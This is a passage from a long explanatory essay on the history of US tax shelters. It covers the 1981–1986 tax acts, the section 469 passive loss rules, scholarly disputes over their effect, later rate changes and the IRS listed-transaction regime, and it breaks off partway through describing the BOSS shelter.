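To encourage investment, the same act let investors depreciate buildings over as little as 15 years and most equipment over three, five or ten years, often much less than its useful life. Depreciating a $100,000 building in equal amounts over 15 years gives a deduction of $6,667 a year, more than in Samwick's example, which uses the 18-year period Congress adopted later. Vineyards and fruit trees qualified for five-year depreciation and the investment tax credit. Syndicates could now do as well by buying an established orchard as by planting one, so the 1976 restriction on planting costs mattered less.

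The act also cut the top income tax rate from 70 percent to 50 percent, which made each deduction worth less. An investor who had paid the 70 percent rate now needed 40 percent more deductions to save the same amount of tax. As Davenport points out, real estate investors could get them by borrowing more, because the at-risk rules did not apply to real estate. Farm investors did not have this option.

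### Promoters, 1982 and 1984

In 1982 Congress began to penalise the people who sold shelters. A promoter was liable if he made a statement about the tax benefits that he knew or should have known was false, or if he valued an asset at more than twice its true worth. The penalty was the greater of $1,000 or 10 percent of his gross income from the scheme. A promoter could still make a large profit after paying it, and one who accurately described an aggressive scheme owed nothing under this provision.

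The government could also ask a court to stop a promoter from selling a scheme. By June 1983 it had obtained two injunctions, both against illegal trust schemes. Another change in 1982 allowed the IRS to settle a partnership's tax treatment in one proceeding that bound all the partners.

Two years later Congress required promoters to register shelters with the IRS and to keep lists of their investors. In *Tax Administration* (1988), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, found that registration gave local examiners too little information to decide whether to investigate a shelter. GAO also found that the promoter penalty did too little to reduce the financial rewards of selling abusive shelters, and it recommended increasing the penalty significantly.

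Congress used the 1984 act to attack shelters based on payments due far in the future. In one scheme, a partnership bought a $30,000 property with a $20,000 mortgage that carried $620,155 in finance charges over thirty years. The promoters allocated the interest by the Rule of 78s, a formula that assigns more of it to the early years. For a thirty-year loan, it puts 30/465 of the interest in the first year, so the partners claimed a $40,000 deduction, twice the loan itself. The IRS ruled against this method in June 1983.

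In another case Johnson describes, investors in a research partnership each owed the equivalent of $525,000 in Brazilian cruzeiros, payable seven to eleven years later. They tried to deduct the debt immediately, although a court found that inflation would let them pay it off with $184.

Johnson observes that Congress defined the problem differently each time: in 1969 as the conversion of ordinary income into capital gain, in 1976 as nonrecourse debt, in 1982 as taxpayers gambling that the IRS would not audit them, and in 1984 as the failure to account for the time value of money. Each description fitted many shelters, but promoters could usually build one without the feature that Congress had just restricted. In January 1987 Johnson heard a promoter boast that the industry had survived all four laws and would survive the Tax Reform Act of 1986 too. The promoter was wrong about the 1986 act,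 which limited investors' use of losses from a whole category of businesses.

### The size of the market and the backlog

The partnership figures below come from Petska's *Further Examinations of Tax Shelters in the Post-Reform World*, and the audit figures from GAO's *Tax Administration* (1986). The last column counts returns with shelter issues that were still under examination at the end of the fiscal year.

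| Year | Losses of unprofitable limited partnerships | Partners in them | Returns under examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $23.5 billion | 2.5 million | 248,828 |
| 1982 | $26.7 billion | 2.7 million | 284,828 |
| 1983 | $30.4 billion | 2.9 million | 334,549 |
| 1984 | $36.6 billion | 3.6 million | 365,959 |
| 1985 | $43.5 billion | 4.2 million | 378,112 |

Public sales of partnership shares reached $13.1 billion in 1986. Samwick reports that limited partnerships had net losses of $18.7 billion in 1983 and $35.5 billion in 1986, after subtracting the income of profitable partnerships. In *Partnerships Passive Losses and Tax Reform*, Nelson and Petska attribute $26.7 billion of the 1986 net loss to businesses that operated or leased real estate.

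Some of these losses were genuine, because oil prices fell sharply and developers had built too much in parts of the South and West. But the number of partners grew along with the losses. Investors normally avoid businesses that lose money, so Petska takes this growth as a sign that they wanted the deductions. Nelson and Petska also looked at people with at least $250,000 of income before losses who paid less than 5 percent of it in tax. Partnership losses offset 36 percent of this group's income in 1983 and nearly 48 percent in 1986.

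The IRS put more effort into shelters throughout this period. GAO's *With Better Management Information, IRS Could Further Improve Its Efforts* reported that shelters took up 2.5 percent of examiners' time in fiscal 1979 and 8.9 percent in early 1983. Examiners closed 141,423 shelter returns in fiscal 1985, almost three times as many as in 1981, but received 153,576 new ones. The number of shelter cases in litigation grew from 3,503 in fiscal 1980 to about 30,000 by December 1985. Between October 1982 and December 1985, the IRS assessed about $8.2 billion in extra tax and penalties on shelter returns, and taxpayers contested 91 percent of it.

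## The passive loss rules of 1986

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and cut back many of the special deductions and credits that Congress uses to encourage particular investments. It also added section 469 to the tax code, which limits deductions for losses from almost any business in which the taxpayer does not work. According to *Tax Policy and the Passive Loss Rules* (Hymel 1998), the provision came out of a closed-door retreat of the Senate Finance Committee in April 1986, and Congress held no public hearings on it. The senators needed revenue from high-income taxpayers to help pay for the lower rates. Congressional staff expected section 469 to raise $23.4 billion between 1987 and 1991.

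### Three kinds of income

Section 469 divides income and losses into three categories. Active income comes from a job or from a business in which the taxpayer materially participates. Portfolio income is mainly interest, dividends and royalties, along with gains on the assets that produce them. Passive income comes from most rentals and from businesses in which the taxpayer does not materially participate. Passive losses can offset only passive income. The taxpayer carries any excess forward until she has more passive income or sells her whole interest in the activity.

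Dividends require no work either, but Congress kept them out of the passive category so that investors could not shelter them with passive losses. Goldberg writes in *The Passive Activity Loss Rules* that Congress had a political reason, because it would have looked unfair to let people shelter income from capital but not income from work.

An orthodontist who earns $200,000 from her practice and $10,000 in dividends might also be a limited partner in two businesses. One rents out apartments, and her share of its loss is $30,000 a year. The other runs car washes, and her share of its profit is $8,000. Under the old law her taxable income would have been $188,000. Under section 469 she can use only $8,000 of the apartment loss, so she pays tax on $210,000 and carries $22,000 forward. After two such years she has $44,000 of unused losses.

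At the start of the third year she sells her interest in the apartments. Suppose they kept their value and all her losses came from depreciation. The deductions have lowered her basis by $60,000, so she has a gain of $60,000. Her unused losses cancel $44,000 of it, and she deducts none of them from her income from the practice. Suppose instead that the apartments fell in value and her gain is only $35,000. The unused losses cancel that gain and the year's $8,000 from the car washes. She deducts the remaining $1,000 from her other income, which matches what the two investments together lost over the three years.

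The sale therefore shows how much of the loss was genuine, so there is no need to determine this earlier. A sale does not release unused tax credits, however, because they are unlikely to represent real costs, as Mayer (1991) explains in a report for the Congressional Research Service. If the orthodontist dies before selling, the increase in basis that her heirs receive cancels an equal amount of her unused losses.

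Congress phased the rule in for people who already held such investments when the act became law in October 1986. If the orthodontist was one of them and had the same $22,000 of excess losses each year, the rule affected her as follows.

| Year | Share disallowed | Loss carried forward | Loss still deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 35% | $7,700 | $14,300 |
| 1988 | 60% | $13,200 | $8,800 |
| 1989 | 80% | $17,600 | $4,400 |
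| 1990 | 90% | $19,800 | $2,200 |
| 1991 | 100% | $22,000 | $0 |

The alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation with fewer deductions, reduced this relief for some investors by adding the deductible part back to their income.

### Who participates

The exemption for people who work in the business came from Senator Russell Long. As Johnson recounts, Long argued that people do not go broke in order to claim tax deductions. The statute requires involvement that is regular, continuous and substantial, and the Treasury Department turned this phrase into seven tests. Under the IRS's *Publication 925*, the current guide for taxpayers, a person materially participates in a business if she meets any one of them:

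- She works in it for more than 500 hours during the year.
- She does substantially all of the work that anyone does in it.
- She works in it for more than 100 hours, and nobody else works longer.
- She works more than 100 hours in each of several businesses, without passing another test in any of them, and more than 500 hours in all of them together.
- She materially participated in five of the previous ten years.
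- The business provides personal services, such as medicine or law, and she materially participated in any three earlier years.
- She works in it for more than 100 hours, and the circumstances as a whole show regular, continuous and substantial involvement.

The law presumes that limited partners do not participate, since they traditionally lose their limited liability if they help run the business. A limited partner can overcome the presumption only by working more than 500 hours or by having participated enough in earlier years.

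Rentals are passive no matter how much the landlord works, because Congress reasoned that they need little management for the amount of capital invested. Small landlords get an allowance, which Goldberg attributes to beach apartments being "commonplace among voters". Someone who makes the main decisions about a rental property, such as approving tenants, can deduct up to $25,000 of losses from other income. The allowance shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100,000. A landlord with a salary of $120,000 and a rental loss of $31,000 can therefore deduct $15,000 and must carry $16,000 forward.

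Congress also exempted investors in oil and gas wells who accept unlimited liability. Oil prices had collapsed, and Congress wanted to attract outside money to the industry.

### Why the rule needed no list of schemes

Promoters had escaped earlier laws by changing a crop, a loan or an accounting method, which required nothing new of their clients. Section 469 depends instead on what the client does, such as working 500 hours a year in the business, and a promoter cannot do that work for them. For a dentist, that is about ten hours a week, and most dentists could earn more by spending that time on patients. In the model of substitution, the rule made the nearest unblocked strategy expensive for almost everyone who had been buying shelters.

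The rule also meant that Congress did not have to decide which deductions were artificial, as it would have under the limit on artificial losses that it dropped in 1976. Section 469 treats a loss from generous depreciation the same as a loss from a restaurant without customers.

The rules therefore also applied to genuine losses. An investor who puts $50,000 into a friend's restaurant as a limited partner loses real money if the restaurant spends it all in a year, but if she has no passive income, she cannot deduct the loss until she disposes of her interest. At a tax rate of 28 percent, the deduction is worth $14,000. Waiting ten years for it costs her about $5,400 if she could have earned 5 percent a year. Goldberg saw no justification for this, and Mayer pointed out that it could discourage investments that made sense without any tax advantage. Taxpayers had $13.9 billion of passive losses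 disallowed in 1987, but that figure does not separate real losses from artificial ones.

The rules also required heavy record-keeping. Hymel counts as many as eight separate amounts that the owner of one depreciable property might have to track. In 1988 the chief judge of the Tax Court predicted that disputes over passive losses would replace shelter cases, but Hymel found only ten reported cases on section 469 in 1996 and nine in 1997. Although reported cases understate the number of disputes, these counts are far below the roughly 30,000 shelter cases that the courts faced at the end of 1985.

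### Manufacturing passive income

Investors with unused passive losses now wanted passive income, and investments that supplied it became known as "passive income generators", or PIGs. In one of Goldberg's examples, a partnership buys a building without borrowing and leases it back to the seller. The rent is almost as predictable as bond interest, but it counts as passive, so the partners can offset it with losses from their old shelters. Leasing land to a parking company works even better because land does not depreciate, so all the rent is taxable income.

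The Treasury Department risked allowing a tax shelter however it classified these leases. If it classified them as portfolio investments, investors who leased out property bought with borrowed money could escape section 469 and deduct their losses. If it classified them as passive, investors could replace their bonds with leases and shelter the income. The department used its authority from Congress to reclassify several kinds of passive income as nonpassive, while leaving losses from the same investments passive. Goldberg had doubted that courts would accept such one-sided regulations, but the IRS still applies them. The regulations cover rent from land and rent that an owner charges a business in which she works.

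Goldberg thought the larger threat came from master limited partnerships, profitable businesses whose partnership interests trade like shares. They could have supplied passive income to anyone with a brokerage account. Congress responded by separating each publicly traded partnership from the investor's other passive activities, so that losses from those activities cannot offset the partnership's income. It also taxed some of these partnerships as corporations.

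An investor can still use losses from one private partnership to offset profits from another. Petska and Nelson, in *Partnerships and Tax Shelters*, found that American partnerships went from a combined net loss of $17.4 billion in 1986 to a net profit of $14.5 billion in 1988. Almost all of the change came from higher profits at profitable partnerships. Losses at the others fell by only $0.7 billion, although the phase-in still let investors deduct part of those losses against nonpassive income. Demand for passive income may explain some of the growth in profits, but investment companies were among the fastest-growing groups, and most of their income could not offset passive losses.

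The response in oil and gas was clearer. The exemption covered general partners but not limited partners. Of the general partnerships extracting oil and gas in 1988, 12.5 percent of the profitable ones and 15.6 percent of the unprofitable ones had started that year, compared with 1.4 and 3.9 percent for limited partnerships. Investors had apparently moved to the exempt form, even though it required them to risk more than their investment.

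### Meeting the participation tests

Other taxpayers tried to turn passive losses into active ones. One test requires more than 500 hours of work in a year, so an owner who has worked 450 hours by December has a reason to add another 51. Hymel reports law professor Joseph Bankman's warning that the tests encourage people to falsify their time records. The IRS does not require a daily log, and an appointment book or a written summary can be enough.

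Owners can also combine businesses that form a sensible economic unit. Suppose a woman works 460 hours a year in her bakeries and 60 in her cinemas, and employees work longer in both. She fails the 500-hour test for each business separately, but if she can treat them as one activity, she passes with 520 hours and can deduct the losses of both.

The rental rule similarly excludes property let for an average stay of seven days or less, because the business then resembles a hotel. A couple who let a holiday flat by the week, rarely stay there themselves and spend 120 hours working on it can deduct its losses from their salaries, as long as nobody else works on it longer than they do.

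The IRS has supplemented the hour counts with tests of purpose. Work that owners do not normally do does not count if avoiding section 469 was a main reason for doing it. Reading financial reports as an investor does not count either, unless the investor is involved in daily operations. The IRS can also regroup a taxpayer's businesses if the original grouping makes no economic sense and was meant to avoid section 469.

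Congress later relaxed the rules for property developers and landlords. Since 1994, rentals have not been automatically passive for someone who spends more than 750 hours a year, and more than half of her working time, in real estate businesses in which she materially participates. She must also materially participate in the rentals themselves. Congressional staff estimated that this exception would cost $2.6 billion over its first five years. If one spouse meets the time requirements alone, a couple filing jointly can deduct the rental losses from the other's salary. For example, a surgeon married to a full-time property manager can still use depreciation on their rentals to shelter her fees.

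### The rule today

Section 469 remains in force, and the 2017 tax act added a cap on business losses that also applies to people who work in their businesses. Individuals can deduct only a limited amount of these losses from other income each year and must carry the rest forward. Porte Brown's *Are You Affected by the Excess Business Loss Rule?* gives the 2025 limit as $313,000 for a single person and $626,000 for a couple. If the surgeon and her husband had a rental loss of $900,000 and no other business income, they could deduct $626,000 that year and carry forward $274,000. The cap was due to expire after 2028, but Congress made it permanent in July 2025. EY (2025) reports that the new law also restarts the inflation adjustment from $250,000 in 2026, which lowers the limit.

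The older restrictions remain in the code. In *Tax Rules That Can Be Repealed or Modified*, Nellen (2025) lists four limits that a partner may have to apply in order: her basis, the at-risk rules of 1976, section 469 and the cap. Nellen argues that the at-risk rules are now redundant and should be repealed. She also criticises a 1981 definition of a tax shelter that can cover an ordinary company if more than 35 percent of its losses go to owners who only provide money. Such a company loses access to simpler accounting methods, even though section 469 already restricts those owners' losses.

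### The dispute over participation

Many legal scholars thought Congress had attacked the wrong problem. Lawrence Zelenak, whose argument Hymel adopts, compared two purchases of a $100 building. The building brings in $10 a year and loses $2 in value, but the law allows $5 of depreciation. A buyer who pays cash earns $8 and reports $5. A buyer who borrows the whole price at 8 percent earns nothing and reports a loss of $3. Both understate their income by $3, yet section 469 can affect only the borrower, because only she has a loss to deduct from other income. Zelenak concluded that Congress should have corrected the depreciation allowance.

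Robert Peroni objected that the rule treats all passive losses as artificial and penalises people who can run a business well in a few hours. Bankman added that it pushes investors towards safer passive investments, which are less likely to leave them with unusable losses. Theodore Sims, who had studied shelters built on inflated debts to the seller, also regarded the preferences as the real problem. He thought other reforms would have been enough to stop the abuse.

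Johnson agreed with part of this criticism. He called passivity "a terrible diagnosis" of what was wrong with shelters, and suspected that the rule protected insiders by reserving artificial losses for them. But he supported delaying the losses, and suggested also delaying them for people who work in the business. He thought section 469 had succeeded "beyond anybody's expectations". Roger Mentz, who ran tax policy at the Treasury in 1986, had told him that the passive loss rules were cosmetic and would not hold.

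The critics were right that a taxpayer's participation in a business is a poor test of whether its losses are real, but it is a much better test of whether the taxpayer bought those losses from a promoter, because the typical buyer was a busy professional with no time for a second business. Correcting every tax preference would have been more accurate than testing for participation, but Congress wanted to keep many of the preferences.

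In early 1997 a committee of the American Bar Association's tax section met to decide which parts of the tax code were obsolete. According to Hymel, the members agreed that the shelter industry of the 1970s and 1980s was gone and that section 469 had little theoretical justification. They could not agree on whether section 469 had ended the industry, because Congress had also cut tax rates and preferences. Hymel wanted the section repealed but acknowledged that the data were inconclusive.

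## Lower tax rates and smaller subsidies as a defence

Section 469 limited how investors could use a shelter's losses, and other parts of the 1986 act made those losses smaller and less valuable. Congress cut the top rate of income tax from 50 to 28 percent, so a $1,000 deduction that had saved $500 now saved $280. It repealed the investment tax credit. It also ended the exclusion of 60 percent of long-term capital gains, which raised the top rate on those gains from 20 to 28 percent. Owners of buildings had been able to depreciate them over 15 to 19 years, but now had to take 27.5 years for housing and 31.5 years for other property.

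At a tax rate of 50 percent, a taxpayer will spend up to 50 cents to shelter a dollar of income. Cutting the rate to 28 percent lowers that limit to 28 cents, which makes every scheme that costs between the two amounts unprofitable, including those officials don't know about. Schemes that cost less than 28 cents remain profitable.

### The value of a deduction

Many shelters let an investor deduct a dollar now and report an extra dollar of income later. Let t₀ be the tax rate when she deducts it, t₁ the rate when she reports it, n the number of years between and r the yearly return she can earn after tax. In today's money, the deduction is worth

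t₀ − t₁/(1 + r)ⁿ.

Under the old law, an investor could deduct a building's depreciation at 50 percent and pay 20 percent on the matching gain when she sold. If she sold after five years, each dollar of depreciation was worth 0.50 − 0.20/1.469, or about 36 cents, at a discount rate of 8 percent. After the reform both rates were 28 percent, and the dollar was worth about 9 cents. Cutting the top rate alone would have left it worth 20 cents, and repealing the capital gains exclusion alone would have left it worth 16 cents.

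The formula also shows that section 469, by delaying the deduction, stops deferral but not conversion. If the investor has to wait until the sale for her deduction, and both rates are the same, the deduction and the gain cancel out. With the old rates of 50 and 20 percent, she would still make 30 cents on the dollar at the sale, worth about 20 cents today.

An expected cut in tax rates briefly makes deferring income more attractive. Someone who deferred a dollar of income from 1986 to 1988 deducted it at 50 percent and later paid tax on it at 28 percent, a gain of about 26 cents including interest. Samwick notes that an investment newsletter, the Stanger Report, described how to do this with cattle.

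### Comparing the 1986 changes

Samwick calculated how the changes affected the yearly return on his model shelters. On the $100,000 property, the longer schedule cuts annual depreciation from $5,556 to $3,175. Together with the lower rate, this reduces the first year's tax saving from $4,278 to $1,729. The investor, who would have ended the year with $528 in hand, now has to pay in another $2,021. His return falls from 21.88 to 14.17 percent, and the passive loss rules then reduce it only to 13.15 percent.

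The table shows annual returns in percent. In the last column, the investor in the equipment lease also owes the promoter $30,000 that neither of them expects her to repay.

| Law | Property | Equipment, no debt | Equipment, half borrowed | Equipment, inflated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 21.88 | 8.22 | 14.38 | 43.08 |
| Before 1986, without the credit | n/a | 5.64 | 6.81 | 19.12 |
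| Before 1986, with the loss rules | n/a | 6.58 | 7.47 | 10.76 |
| After 1986, without the loss rules | 14.17 | 7.24 | 7.28 | 12.06 |
| After 1986, with the loss rules | 13.15 | 6.78 | 5.81 | 6.78 |

For equipment bought without debt, repealing the credit alone cuts the return from 8.22 to 5.64 percent, while the loss rules alone cut it to 6.58. The lower tax rate raises the return from 5.64 to 7.24 percent because the investor eventually sells the equipment for $9,000 and pays ordinary tax on all of it. The lower tax on the sale outweighs the smaller saving from her deductions.

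Lower tax rates also made borrowing less attractive. A loan at 10 percent interest cost a top-rate taxpayer 5 percent after tax under the old law and 7.2 percent under the new one. With the loss rules in force, she would borrow at 7.2 percent to earn 6.78 percent.

Samwick concludes that the loss rules mattered less than the other reforms, especially the repeal of the credit and the capital gains exclusion. His property figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because he adds the loss rules last, after the other changes have removed most of the tax advantage. Applying the loss rules alone to the old law by his method gives a return of about 18.3 percent, a cut of about 3.5 percentage points instead of one. The other changes alone cut the return by 7.7 points. For the lease half financed by borrowing, the loss rules did nearly as much as repealing the credit, although he assumes that they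 would have delayed the credit as well as the deductions.

The result is different for cattle feeding, which offered only deferral. The loss rules ended that benefit for investors without other passive income, but the new tax rates had already reduced its value for many of them. Under the 1986 rates, a couple whose income was about to drop from $180,000 to $60,000 could save $3,531 by moving $60,000 of income into the second year. Under the 1988 rates, the same move would cost them $943, because it put more of their income into a band where a surcharge raised the marginal rate to 33 percent.

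### Who gained from shelters

A promoter needs customers who gain more from the investment than other people do. Samwick used a panel of tax returns to identify these customers. Returns from before 1986 do not separate passive losses from others, so he looked for people who had partnership losses in 1986 and reported passive partnership income or losses in the next four years. He found 246 of them among 10,341 returns. The 14 percent of them in the 50 percent bracket had half the group's partnership losses. Weighted by the size of the losses, the group's average marginal rate was 41 percent in 1986 and would have been 27 percent under the 1988 rules.

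Under the old law, the model property returned 21.88 percent to an investor in the 50 percent bracket and 20.04 percent to one in the 32 percent bracket. After the reform, it returned more to an investor taxed at 28 percent than to one taxed at 33 percent, even without the loss rules. High-bracket investors would probably do better with tax-exempt municipal bonds. Samwick argues that an investment that no longer favours people with high tax rates is hardly a tax shelter in the usual sense.

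Samwick makes an exception for shelters that inflate the price of an asset with a debt to the seller. In the last column of the table, the new rates and the repeal of the credit leave a return of 12.06 percent. The loss rules reduce it to 6.78 percent, exactly what the lease earns at its true price, so they remove the whole benefit of the fake debt. He still considers the rules unnecessary, because Sims's proposed rule would have done the same without affecting genuine losses. In 1987 Congress began charging sellers interest on the tax they postponed in instalment sales, which made most such deals unprofitable.

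### Objections to the study

Samwick's examples show what investors could earn, but he did not measure how investors responded to each change. In a comment published with the study, the economist Roger Gordon wrote that the examples leave out two important sources of profit.

Before the 1986 reform, investors could reduce their combined tax by reselling buildings. When a building sold for more than its basis, the buyer could start depreciating it again from the higher price. At 8 percent interest and with an 18-year schedule, each extra dollar of basis gave a top-rate buyer deductions worth about 26 cents, while the seller paid 20 cents of tax. The two could share the difference, and the sale could later be repeated. With the 1986 rates and a 31.5-year schedule, the buyer gained about 10 cents and the seller paid 28. This supports Samwick's view that the other reforms accounted for much of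 the decline in tax shelters.

Gordon's point about borrowing counts against this defence. The 1986 act also stopped people from deducting interest on most personal debts other than mortgages. Without the loss rules, they could have borrowed through a partnership and deducted the interest that way. Gordon and Slemrod had estimated that in 1983 arbitrage through borrowing cost the government more than it collected in tax on the returns from real investment. Gordon therefore thought the loss rules, though inelegant, remained the main limit on such arbitrage.

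Samwick and Gordon also disagreed about what the disallowed losses showed. The rules disallowed between $15.3 billion and $20.9 billion of losses a year from 1987 to 1990, in 1990 dollars. Samwick estimated that delaying $20 billion of deductions by a year was worth only about $0.4 billion to the government. Gordon replied that sensible investors would rearrange their holdings to avoid losses they could not use, so the losses that remained were weak evidence of what investors would do if Congress repealed the rules.

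### The fall in partnership sales

Public sales of limited partnerships had grown for fifteen years before the reform. They peaked at $13.1 billion in 1986, then fell to $7.6 billion by 1989 and $2.6 billion by 1992. These figures cannot settle the dispute, because anyone buying a new partnership after the act faced the loss rules, the lower rates and the slower depreciation together.

Tax returns show that the loss rules had some effect of their own. According to Petska's *Partnerships, Partners, and Tax Shelters after Tax Reform, 1987-1989*, the partnership losses that individuals claimed fell from $61.2 billion in 1986 to $38.4 billion in 1989. Real estate partnerships, the largest source of losses, still lost slightly more than $50 billion a year. Slower depreciation would have reduced the partnerships' own losses, whereas the loss rules restricted what individual partners could deduct.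 The Treasury Department estimated that the rules disallowed about $10 billion of partnership losses in 1987, when the losses individuals claimed fell by $17 billion.

But the property market was also weak after the earlier overbuilding. Many investors had no good way to sell, so real estate losses might have fallen further in a better market. Petska did not try to separate the effects of the act from those of the economy.

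### The price of lower rates

A rate cut also benefits people who never used a shelter. Suppose a group's income is taxed at 50 percent unless it is sheltered, and the government cuts the rate to 28 percent. Even if all sheltering stops, the government loses revenue unless the group had been sheltering more than 44 percent of its income. *The Truth About Tax Reform* (Graetz, 1988) cites a calculation that about 15 percent of income tax revenue in 1982 came from income taxed at 49 or 50 percent. Many people were therefore paying the top rates, despite a widespread belief that shelters had made those rates meaningless.

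Martin Feldstein's 25th-anniversary comment, *The Tax Reform Act of 1986*, concludes that changes in taxpayers' behaviour offset a substantial part of the revenue the lower rates would otherwise have lost. Congress covered the rest by taxing more kinds of income and raising corporate taxes, even though it cut the top corporate rate from 46 to 34 percent. Under the rules it set for the bill, anyone proposing to restore a tax break had to say who would pay for it. Graetz describes a senator's constituent who lost enthusiasm for restoring the full deduction for business entertainment when it came with a one-point increase in the corporate rate.

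Whether the act made taxes more progressive depends on the baseline. *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform* (Mehrotra and Bayer, 2019) reports an estimate that the act cut total federal taxes by 16 percent for the poorest tenth of taxpayers and raised them by 5 percent for the richest 1 percent. Wealthy people paid more despite the lower top rate because they lost shelters and paid more on capital gains. Congress had aimed to keep the distribution of taxes roughly as it was in 1985. Graetz objected that shelters had already reduced high earners' taxes by then, and that the reform made those savings permanent through lower rates.

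### Why the defence wore off

Graetz warned in 1988 that the low top rate depended on taxing capital gains like other income. Traditional reformers had accepted a 28 percent rate because rich investors would pay it on their gains too. He expected pressure to raise the rate on other income if Congress restored the preference for gains. He also pointed out that Congress had kept all the statutory language distinguishing capital gains from ordinary income, which made the preference easy to restore.

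Instead, the increase in the top rate came first and restored the preference for capital gains. In 1990 Congress raised the top rate to 31 percent to reduce the budget deficit but left the rate on capital gains at 28 percent. In 1993 it raised the top rate to 39.6 percent. The table applies the deferral formula to these rates, again over five years at 8 percent.

| Year of law | Top ordinary rate | Top capital gains rate | Value of a $1 deduction |
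|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 50% | 20% | 36 cents |
| 1988 | 28% | 28% | 9 cents |
| 1991 | 31% | 28% | 12 cents |
| 1993 | 39.6% | 28% | 21 cents |

The tax breaks also grew again. Mehrotra and Bayer report that special deductions, credits and exclusions cost 8.7 percent of GDP in 1985, 6 percent in 1988 and 7.5 percent by 2002. They blame budget deficits for the higher rates, and think the tax breaks returned because the act had done nothing to stop members of Congress from granting them in return for political support. Graetz (2007), in *Tax Reform Unraveling*, judged the 1986 changes "neither revolutionary nor stable".

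The old partnership industry did not recover when tax rates rose again, which is some evidence that the loss rules mattered more than Samwick thought, though not conclusive, because the investment credit had not returned and depreciation on buildings was still slow. Even on the 1986 schedule, a year's depreciation on Samwick's property, deducted five years before the sale, was worth about $650 at the 1993 rates, compared with about $2,000 under the old law. The new shelters of the 1990s mostly served large companies, which paid a 35 percent rate from 1993 and, if widely held, were exempt from the passive loss rules.

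### The rate cuts of 2017 and 2025

The 2017 tax act cut the top individual rate from 39.6 to 37 percent and the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent. Its sponsors compared it to the 1986 reform, but they did not close enough tax breaks to pay for the cuts. Mehrotra and Bayer cite a Congressional Budget Office projection that the act would add about $1.85 trillion to deficits over roughly a decade. They also cite an estimate that it raised after-tax income by 2.9 percent for the richest fifth of households and 0.4 percent for the poorest fifth.

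The 2017 act was also a weaker defence against avoidance, because it widened the gap between the top corporate and individual tax rates. After 1986 the top corporate rate was 6 points above the top individual rate, which encouraged owners to run their businesses as partnerships. After 2017 it was 16 points below, so a business owner could gain by leaving profits in a corporation and postponing the tax on dividends. The act also added a deduction for owners of partnerships and similar businesses, which gave people a reason to describe their earnings as business profit instead of wages.

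Mehrotra and Bayer predicted in 2019 that the law would not last, and that the $10,000 cap on deductions for state and local taxes would be the first of its base-broadening measures to go. In July 2025 Congress made the 37 percent rate permanent but raised the cap to about $40,000 for most taxpayers until 2030. It also again let businesses deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately. At a 37 percent rate, deferring a dollar of ordinary income for five years is worth about 12 cents, compared with 9 cents in 1988.

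## Listing known shelters and their variants

The corporate shelters of the 1990s used many unrelated parts of the tax code, so Congress had no single category, like passive losses, that it could restrict. In one popular shelter, a company insured its employees' lives, borrowed against the policies and deducted the interest, while the policies grew in value untaxed. Kenneth Kies, then chief of staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, described a company "wiring out a billion dollars of premium in the morning" and borrowing it back in the afternoon. This created another $35 million of tax savings each year. Congress passed provisions against the shelter in 1996 and 1997, and the committee's staff expected the two to raise over $18 billion in ten years.

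In a lease-in, lease-out transaction, or LILO, an American company leased property, such as a tram network, from a foreign city and immediately leased it back to the city, which kept running the trams. The company borrowed money to prepay its rent, and the city deposited most of the prepayment with an affiliate of the lender to cover what it owed under the second lease. Most of the borrowed money therefore returned to the lender's corporate group. The company claimed large deductions in the early years and reported the matching income much later. The Treasury Department understood that the after-tax return on some of these deals could exceed 18 percent.

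By 1999 the department considered it "untenable" to respond to each shelter separately. Officials could not find most of the shelters in use, and they lacked the time and expertise to keep up with those they did find. Litigating a single case, *ACM Partnership*, cost the government over $2 million, and several cases about almost identical products were waiting behind it. The department wanted a general test of economic substance, which Congress did not enact until 2010. The department also wanted early warning of new schemes, and it could require much of that by regulation.

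### How a listing works

On February 28, 2000, the Treasury Department began requiring corporations to report certain transactions with their tax returns, and the IRS published its first list of such transactions. A listed transaction is one that the IRS has formally identified as tax avoidance, or one that is "substantially similar". The first list included lease schemes that gave the income to one party and the deductions to another, and deals that were worthwhile only because of their foreign tax credits.

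Listing a scheme gives the IRS more information and makes it riskier for taxpayers to keep quiet about using it. A listing does not ban the scheme, which British regulations can now do, or change the tax that anyone owes. The IRS still has to examine the return and defend its view in court.

A participant files a form describing the transaction and sends a copy to the IRS office that analyses shelters. Material advisers must also report the transaction and keep lists of their clients. The IRS's *Syndicated Conservation Easement Transactions as Listed Transactions* (2024) explains that material advisers generally include anyone who makes a statement about the tax effects of a listed transaction and earns more than $10,000 from it. This can include an appraiser, even one the client hired after the deal was complete.

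In 2004 Congress added a penalty for failing to report a listed transaction. An individual now owes 75 percent of the tax she saved, with a minimum of $5,000 and a maximum of $100,000. The limits for companies are twice as high. The extended time limit for audits may matter more. The IRS normally has three years after someone files a return to assess more tax. If she fails to report a listed transaction, that period does not end until a year after she reports it or her adviser gives the IRS the client list.

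The duty to report also covers deals that taxpayers made before the listing. Suppose an investor claimed a deduction on a return she filed in April 2022, and the IRS listed the transaction in October 2024. The IRS still had time to assess more tax on her return under the three-year limit, so she had to report the transaction. Some critics of the easement listing called this retroactive and compared it to involuntary servitude under the Thirteenth Amendment. The IRS replied that the law only required taxpayers to file a form after the listing.

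The "substantially similar" clause covers variants. A transaction is substantially similar if it is meant to produce the same or similar tax results and either resembles the listed one in its facts or uses the same or a similar strategy. The regulations require the clause to be read broadly, in favour of disclosure. In Arbital's terms, the IRS describes X, and the clause extends the duty to disclose to an unspecified set of X′. Taxpayers who are unsure whether a deal is covered can report it as a precaution or ask the IRS for a private ruling.

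### BOSS and Son of BOSS

In June 1999 Congress stopped companies from using debts attached to property to inflate their tax basis in it. That December the IRS challenged BOSS (bond and option sales strategy), another shelter that used property with debts attached. *Regulators Shut Down BOSS Tax-Shelter Plan* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) reported that PricewaterhouseCoopers and other large accounting firms were marketing it.

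The IRS's *Tax Avoidance Using Distributions of Encumbered Property* (1999) describes the steps of one shelter. Suppose wealthy investors form a partnership, which pays $10 million for the common stock of a new foreign corporation. The corporation borrows $10 million from a bank, buys securities and pledges them as collateral for the loan. It then distributes the pledged securities to the partnership, so the investors have their money back and the common stock is worth almost nothing.

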